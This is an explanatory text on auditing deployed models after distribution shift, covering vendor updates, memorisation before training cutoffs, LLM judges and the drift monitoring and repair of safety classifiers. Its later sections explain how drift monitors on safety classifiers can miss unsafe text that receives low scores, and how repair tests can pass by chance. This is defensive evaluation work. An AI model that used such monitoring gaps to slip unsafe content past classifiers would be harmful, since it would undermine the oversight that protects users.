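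Wrong labels could also produce some of the effect. If a normal X-ray is labelled abnormal, a better model is more likely to call it normal and be marked wrong. The comparison with the images most often classified wrongly doesn't rule this out, because images that almost every model gets wrong don't help distinguish good models from bad ones. A difference in labelling standards between the hospitals would have the same effect, since a model that had learned the old standard well would disagree more often with the new labels.

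Salaudeen's group has shown that a strong overall correlation can coexist with many images on which better models do consistently worse. It is less certain whether those images form groups of patients, and whether shortcuts in the training data cause the effect. An operator choosing a replacement model could have the candidates tested directly on the harmed subgroup. The auditor defines the subgroup using half of the post-shift cases, has experts check the labels in the other half, and compares the candidates' recall on subgroup members in that second half.

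## Auditing language models and safety classifiers

A company that rents a language model may not get to choose when to replace it. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can change the model's weights, hidden instructions or content filters without notice. The company can then test the old model only while the provider keeps it running.

Many providers offer dated versions that stay fixed for some months. An auditor should use one where possible and log the version the provider reports for each answer. Even a fixed version can answer the same question differently the second time, so a few changed answers are not evidence of an update. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on puzzles from an online forum and gave two of the models the same 215 puzzles twice, in identical wording. Accuracy moved by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 answers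 changed from right to wrong, and a similar number changed the other way.

### Old and new models on old and new questions

Suppose the provider updates the model at about the time that customers start to ask different questions. The auditor needs four scores, because there are two models and two sets of questions. These are invented:

| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 70% |
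| New model | 85% | 82% |

The old model's accuracy is 80 per cent on the old questions and 70 per cent on the new ones, where the updated model's is 82 per cent. In use, the company sees only the first and last of these figures, which look like a small improvement. It doesn't see that accuracy fell ten points when the questions changed and rose 12 points with the update.

The ten-point loss is Δ, the change that an audit of a frozen model estimates. If the update is counted first, the same two-point gain splits into a gain of five on the old questions and a loss of three when the questions change. Which figures matter depends on the decision. If the company is considering a return to the old version, it should compare 70 with 82. If another of its products still runs the old version, that product has probably lost about ten points.

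The old model's score on the new questions is the easiest to lose, because the provider may retire the model before anyone has labelled those questions. To avoid this, the auditor can send new questions to the old model as they arrive, store its answers and grade them once the questions are labelled.

### Commercial services on fixed data

In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of updates alone by sending the same labelled datasets to commercial services in spring 2020 and again a year later. The services recognised speech, the sentiment of a text or the emotion in a face. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of service and dataset. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell by seven points on one set of spoken digits, partly because it transcribed more fours as fives.

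After an update, Amazon's sentiment service became more accurate on negative Yelp reviews and slightly less accurate on positive ones. Correctly classified negative reviews rose by 2.7 points as a share of all reviews, while correctly classified positive reviews fell by 0.6, so overall accuracy rose by about two points. The two classes were of similar size, so recall rose by roughly five points for negative reviews and fell by roughly one for positive reviews. A company using the service to find satisfied customers would have found slightly fewer of them after the update.

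Chen and colleagues already had labels, but each call to a service costs money, so they designed a sampling method called MASA to save calls. It groups the items by true class and by how difficult a cheap model finds them, and spends more calls on groups where the service's answers vary. If *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of a group's items that get answer *j*, the group's uncertainty is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{1-\sum_j p_j^2}$$

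The best number of calls for a group is proportional to its size times σ. If the answers are split 90 to 10 in one group and 50 to 50 in another of the same size, σ is 0.42 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so the second group should get 63 per cent of the calls. Nobody knows σ in advance, so MASA re-estimates it as the answers come in. For Amazon's service and the Yelp reviews, MASA needed 4,500 calls to reach a precision that took 19,700 with simple random sampling. Across the 12 changed cases, it needed 51 to 94 per cent fewer calls.

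The researchers kept the data constant to isolate the effect of the updates, as in the GPT-4 prime-number dispute. They left for later work the case where both the data and the service change. Reusing a public dataset year after year also has a drawback for language models, because a later version may have been trained on it.

### Questions from before the training cutoff

A language model learns from text collected up to a date called its training cutoff. If a question and its answer were published before that date, the model may have memorised them, which would inflate its baseline accuracy. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the old questions and gets 70 per cent of all others right. It will score 76 per cent on the old questions and 70 per cent on new ones of equal difficulty, so an auditor will find a six-point drop caused by memorisation rather than a shift. If the new model's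 cutoff falls after the new questions appeared, memorisation may also have inflated its score of 82 per cent in the table.

Dated benchmarks, which record when each question appeared, let an auditor compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff. *BioStudyBench* (2026) dates each biomedical paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, which ruled out 95 candidates that had appeared earlier as preprints. It also warns that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work. The cutoff may also be unclear. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), one model's main training data end in September 2025, but the data for its later training run to May 2026. Some developers state no cutoff.

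The comparison by Sharma and colleagues is among the newest. Their evaluation set has 163 puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 56 from May and June 2026. All nine models did worse on the newest puzzles. Three of them were:

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 or earlier | May and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | by April 2026 | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 66.7% | 60.7% |
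| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | June 2026 | 56.5% | 32.0% |

With so few new puzzles, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-6.1 Sol's change runs from about −24 to +4 points, so its drop could be due to chance. All nine models scored lower, but their drops are not independent evidence, because the models answered the same 56 puzzles and tend to fail on the same ones. If those puzzles happened to be a little harder, every model would do worse.

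Sharma and colleagues say that their comparison can't distinguish memorisation from a change in puzzle difficulty. Grok's result is a reason to suspect difficulty, because its 24-point drop is the largest in the table even though, given its stated cutoff, it may have seen some of the new puzzles during training.

Other benchmarks give mixed results. In *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), which tests programming, 16 models did on average only 3.5 per cent worse on tasks from after June 2024. In *ORQA* (2026), which tests professional knowledge, most models did as well or better on questions from after their cutoffs, though GPT-5.4 had only three such questions. Memorisation can matter more for choosing a model than these averages suggest. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on forecasting questions, then re-ranked them on only those that none of the models could have memorised, and Claude Opus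 fell from second place to ninth.

### Memorised questions and harder questions

One way to tell whether a drop in score reflects memorisation or harder questions is to change the old questions so that a memorised answer no longer helps. *AlgoBench* (2026) did this with programming problems. GPT-4o solved 82.4 per cent of the original problems from 2020 and 63.8 per cent of those from 2024, a drop of 18.6 points. On altered versions, its score was 38.2 points lower for 2020 and 23.1 points lower for 2024, which leaves about 44 per cent and 41 per cent. If altering a problem removes the benefit of memory, difficulty explains only about 3.5 points of the drop, and most of the rest is consistent with memorisation. The altered problems may be harder for other reasons, but that affects the estimate only if the extra difficulty differs between the two years.

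The way questions are written affects results even when a study isn't designed to test it. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) created two kinds of question from the same collection of research papers. For the first kind, they used a language model to turn theorems into problems that take several steps to solve. All eight models tested scored slightly higher, by 0.4 to 5.9 points, on physics problems from after their cutoffs. For the second kind, models had to fill in terms blanked out of the papers' abstracts. Three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the later abstracts, and three others scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on a related collection.

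They then picked 40 papers from a model's public training data and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answer to each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5 per cent of the blanked abstracts but only 17.5 per cent of the rewritten problems. The model had trained on all 40 papers, so the absence of a drop after the cutoff doesn't prove that a model never saw the material.

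A second approach compares the audited model with a control model that can't have seen either set of questions. Suppose (again with invented scores) that the audited model falls from 80 to 70 per cent and the control from 62 to 56. If both models would have lost the same amount without memorisation, harder questions account for six of the ten points and memorisation for four. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses older models to check difficulty in this way. Its 9,000 questions cover financial facts from each month between January 2023 and September 2026. It locates the month in which a model's accuracy levels off at a lower value, so an auditor can estimate where the model's knowledge ends even if the developer hasn't stated a cutoff.

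Zhang and Stadie (2026) explain in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* why a comparison without a control can mislead. They scored five leading models' forecasts of events that happened at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier events. Models know more about the world just before their cutoff than about the world a year later, and this legitimate knowledge produces the same pattern as memorisation.

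The proposed remedies are to use a control model or to examine accuracy close to the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden fall in accuracy there suggests memorisation. Five models that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison showed no significant sign of memorisation at the cutoffs tested. A control model has to be good enough at the questions to be affected by the same things as the audited model. If it guesses on every question, it will score the same on both sets even if the second is much harder, and the auditor will attribute the audited model's whole drop to memorisation.

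Suitable controls can be hard to find. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) covers 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model had a training cutoff late enough that its training data could have included the questions.

### Grouping errors in free text

A classifier's confusion matrix needs a short list of possible answers. When a model writes free text, the auditor has to create the groups. Suppose the insurer uses a language model to answer questions about its policies and grades 500 answers from each period:

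| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong | 70 | 35 |
| Refused to answer | 10 | 55 |
| Malformed | 20 | 10 |

Accuracy is 80 per cent both times, but refusals have risen from 2 to 11 per cent. A malformed answer is one that the insurer's software can't use, such as a sum of money without a number. Wrong answers, refusals and malformed answers have different consequences and remedies. A refusal may send the customer to an employee, while a wrong answer may lead the customer to cancel a policy. If the provider has tightened its content filter, better instructions about insurance law won't reduce the refusals.

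The auditor can group questions by their expected answer, which takes the place of the true class. For questions about whether a policy covers some damage, the expected answer might be "yes", "no" or "the policy doesn't say". A model that starts to answer "yes" more readily will do better on questions where "yes" is correct and worse on the rest. The auditor should also separate types of task, since a model can fail to look up a date and fail to calculate a refund for different reasons. The groups may overlap. In the puzzle collection, three quarters of the puzzles have more than one tag, such as "riddle" and "wordplay", and the researchers count each puzzle under all its tags. The accuracy for each tag is still valid, but the counts add up to more than the number of puzzles.

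An auditor can sort wrong answers further by reading them. Zhang, Dev and colleagues read 500 wrong answers to their maths and physics problems. Of these, 51 per cent misused a theory or formula, 42 per cent misread the problem and 7 per cent contained a calculation error. If misreadings became much more common after a shift, the auditor would first look at how the questions are phrased.

Missing answers also need their own row. Sharma and colleagues calculate accuracy only over the answers a model returned, and warn that this inflates the scores of slow models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 60.7 per cent this way, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.0 per cent. But Kimi K3 returned no answer for 26 of the 255 puzzles, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered them all. If missing answers count as failures, Kimi K3 drops to 54.5 per cent. An auditor who left them out could report stable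 accuracy after a shift that made the model run out of time on a tenth of the questions.

### Freezing and checking the automated grader

Free-text answers are slow to grade by hand, and exact-match software rejects too many correct ones. In the puzzle study, exact matching accepted only 45 to 60 per cent of the answers counted as correct. A judge, which is a second language model that compares each answer with the reference, accepted the rest.

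The judge has error rates of its own. Let *a* be the audited model's true accuracy, *s* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured accuracy is

$$m = a s + (1-a) f$$

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and the judge model grading it accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The measured accuracy is 78 per cent. If the judge's provider then releases a stricter version that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, measured accuracy falls to 73 per cent, although the audited model is as good as before. The auditor should therefore grade both samples with the same version of the judge, the same instructions and the same reference answers. If that version is about to be withdrawn, the auditor can regrade the stored answers from both periods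 with its successor.

Freezing the judge isn't enough, because its error rates also depend on what it grades. If an update makes the model's answers longer and more cautious, an unchanged judge may reject more correct ones. People should therefore grade a random sample of answers from each period, under the same blind conditions as for other labels. With *s* and *f* estimated separately for each period, the auditor can recover the true accuracy:

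$$a=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

In the example this gives 80 per cent both times.

Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the judges could all make the same mistake. Sharma and colleagues used three judges, which agreed on 95 to 97 per cent of verdicts, and the choice of judge changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points. All three used the same reference answers, which one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had extracted from the forum. A person checked 50 of these answers and found 46 correct.

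Zhang, Dev and colleagues compared their judge with human graders on 500 answers and found 94 per cent agreement. Some of the drops they report on blanked abstracts are below two points, so a judge that was slightly stricter with the later papers could have produced them. Separate agreement rates for answers before and after the cutoff would have helped to rule this out.

A judge's mistakes can also spread to the system it helps to train. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, developed a method for correcting classifiers that flag unsafe text, and trained it on labels from a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-Nano. Those labels matched human labels for 92 and 93 per cent of texts in their two datasets. The correction raised agreement with GPT-5-Nano in all six combinations of classifier and dataset they tested. But agreement with human labels fell in two of the six, where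 the original classifier had matched the human labels better than GPT-5-Nano did.

### The two errors of a safety classifier

A company that runs a chatbot often has a second model check each exchange and block anything unsafe. The share of unsafe text that this safety classifier misses is one minus recall for the unsafe class, and the share of safe text it blocks is one minus recall for the safe class. The auditor should report both shares, because a classifier can easily reduce one by increasing the other. In the largest improvement that Sandoval and Topcu report, agreement with the company's policy rose from 79 to 92 per cent. The corrected classifier caught 81 per cent of the unsafe texts it had missed, but the share of safe texts it blocked rose from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent.

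A general language model can do the same job, but it may not always return a verdict. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that three reasoning models returned no valid score in 100 attempts when their replies were limited to 16 tokens (short pieces of text), because they used up the limit before reaching a verdict. An auditor should count empty replies as failures, because the log will look normal if the surrounding software converts them to a default score of "safe".

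### Detecting shifts across four classifiers

Leong also tested how quickly a monitor can detect a shift without labels, using four safety classifiers, five types of shift and 800 simulated streams of text. The monitor keeps a sliding window of the classifier's latest scores, usually 100 or 200, and compares them with scores from before the shift. For every score *x*, it calculates the share of old scores and the share of recent scores at or below *x*. The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and the monitor raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

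It detected 86.8 per cent of the shifts. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 texts. The threshold has to suit the company's ordinary traffic. On a realistic mixture of texts, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong reset the threshold using that mixture.

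These results concern changes in the classifier's scores, and Leong says they don't measure lost accuracy. The texts before the shift were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the monitor. Suppose such a classifier gives every safe text a score of 0.01 and every unsafe text 0.99. If unsafe texts rise from 1 to 30 per cent of traffic, the largest gap is 29 percentage points. Conversely, if the new unsafe texts get the same low scores as ordinary safe ones, the classifier misses all of them and the monitor doesn't go off.

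### Repair with 300-label audits

Sandoval and Topcu studied how to correct a safety classifier's verdicts after an alarm. Their method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds two small models, called probes, that take its internal state as input. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If the estimated chance is above 50%, the system reverses the verdict. Repairing the system means refitting the probes with new labels.

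The researchers simulated drift by gradually mixing a new category of harmful text into recorded traffic. With ten categories and ten random repetitions of each, they had 100 episodes. In each one, the alarm started the following procedure:

1. Label 300 texts from the current traffic, then use some to refit the probes and the others to calibrate them.
2. Test the new probes on a separate block of 300 labelled texts.
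3. Accept the repair if recall for unsafe text is at most five points below its level before the drift, and the share of safe text blocked is at most five points above.
4. Otherwise label another 300 texts and try again, up to four times in all.

This repaired 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, which covered one audit and the test block. Lifting the limit and using every label the dataset could provide, between 1,817 and 3,720, raised the number of repaired episodes to 87. The other 13 never passed, so a shortage of labels was probably not their main problem.

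An episode counts as repaired if it passed the test, but passing does not guarantee that recall recovered. The new probes had higher recall than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 repairs, and the median change was 1.4 points. The standard error of recall on 300 texts was between three and seven points, about as large as the tolerance. With a standard error of five points, a system whose true recall has fallen by ten points still passes the recall test about 16 per cent of the time. A non-inferiority test would guard against this, but it would need far more than 300 labels.

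Repeated attempts add to the problem. No episode used more than 1,500 labels, the number needed for four audits and one test block, which suggests that every attempt in an episode was tested on the same 300 texts. Each retry is then another chance to pass by luck. If 60 of those texts are unsafe and true recall is 70 per cent, the best of four equally good repairs can appear up to about six points better than it is.

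Once a repair has passed, the auditor should draw a fresh random sample from current traffic, label it and measure both errors again. The auditor should not have used any of these texts to fit the probes or choose among repairs. Reusing the test block would create an adaptivity gap, as tuning on any test data does, so the next repair will need another fresh sample.

This second measurement has to cover both missed unsafe text and wrongly blocked safe text. In one case, after the probes had failed 13 audits in a row, the researchers retrained the classifier itself five times with different random settings. Recall for unsafe text rose by about six points, but four of the five versions now blocked too much safe text. After the researchers refitted the probes with 300 new labels, all five versions met the standard on a large evaluation set, but one failed on a new block of 300 texts by a single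 unsafe text.

All of this drift was artificial, with one new category at a time arriving on a fixed schedule. Real traffic may change in several ways at once. Five further runs came a little closer to that by adding a new category after each successful repair. Three ended when a repair failed. The other two ended because the monitor raised no alarm for the next category, so there was no audit and no way to tell whether the classifier was missing the new texts. A company can avoid depending on the monitor by also labelling a random sample at regular intervals.
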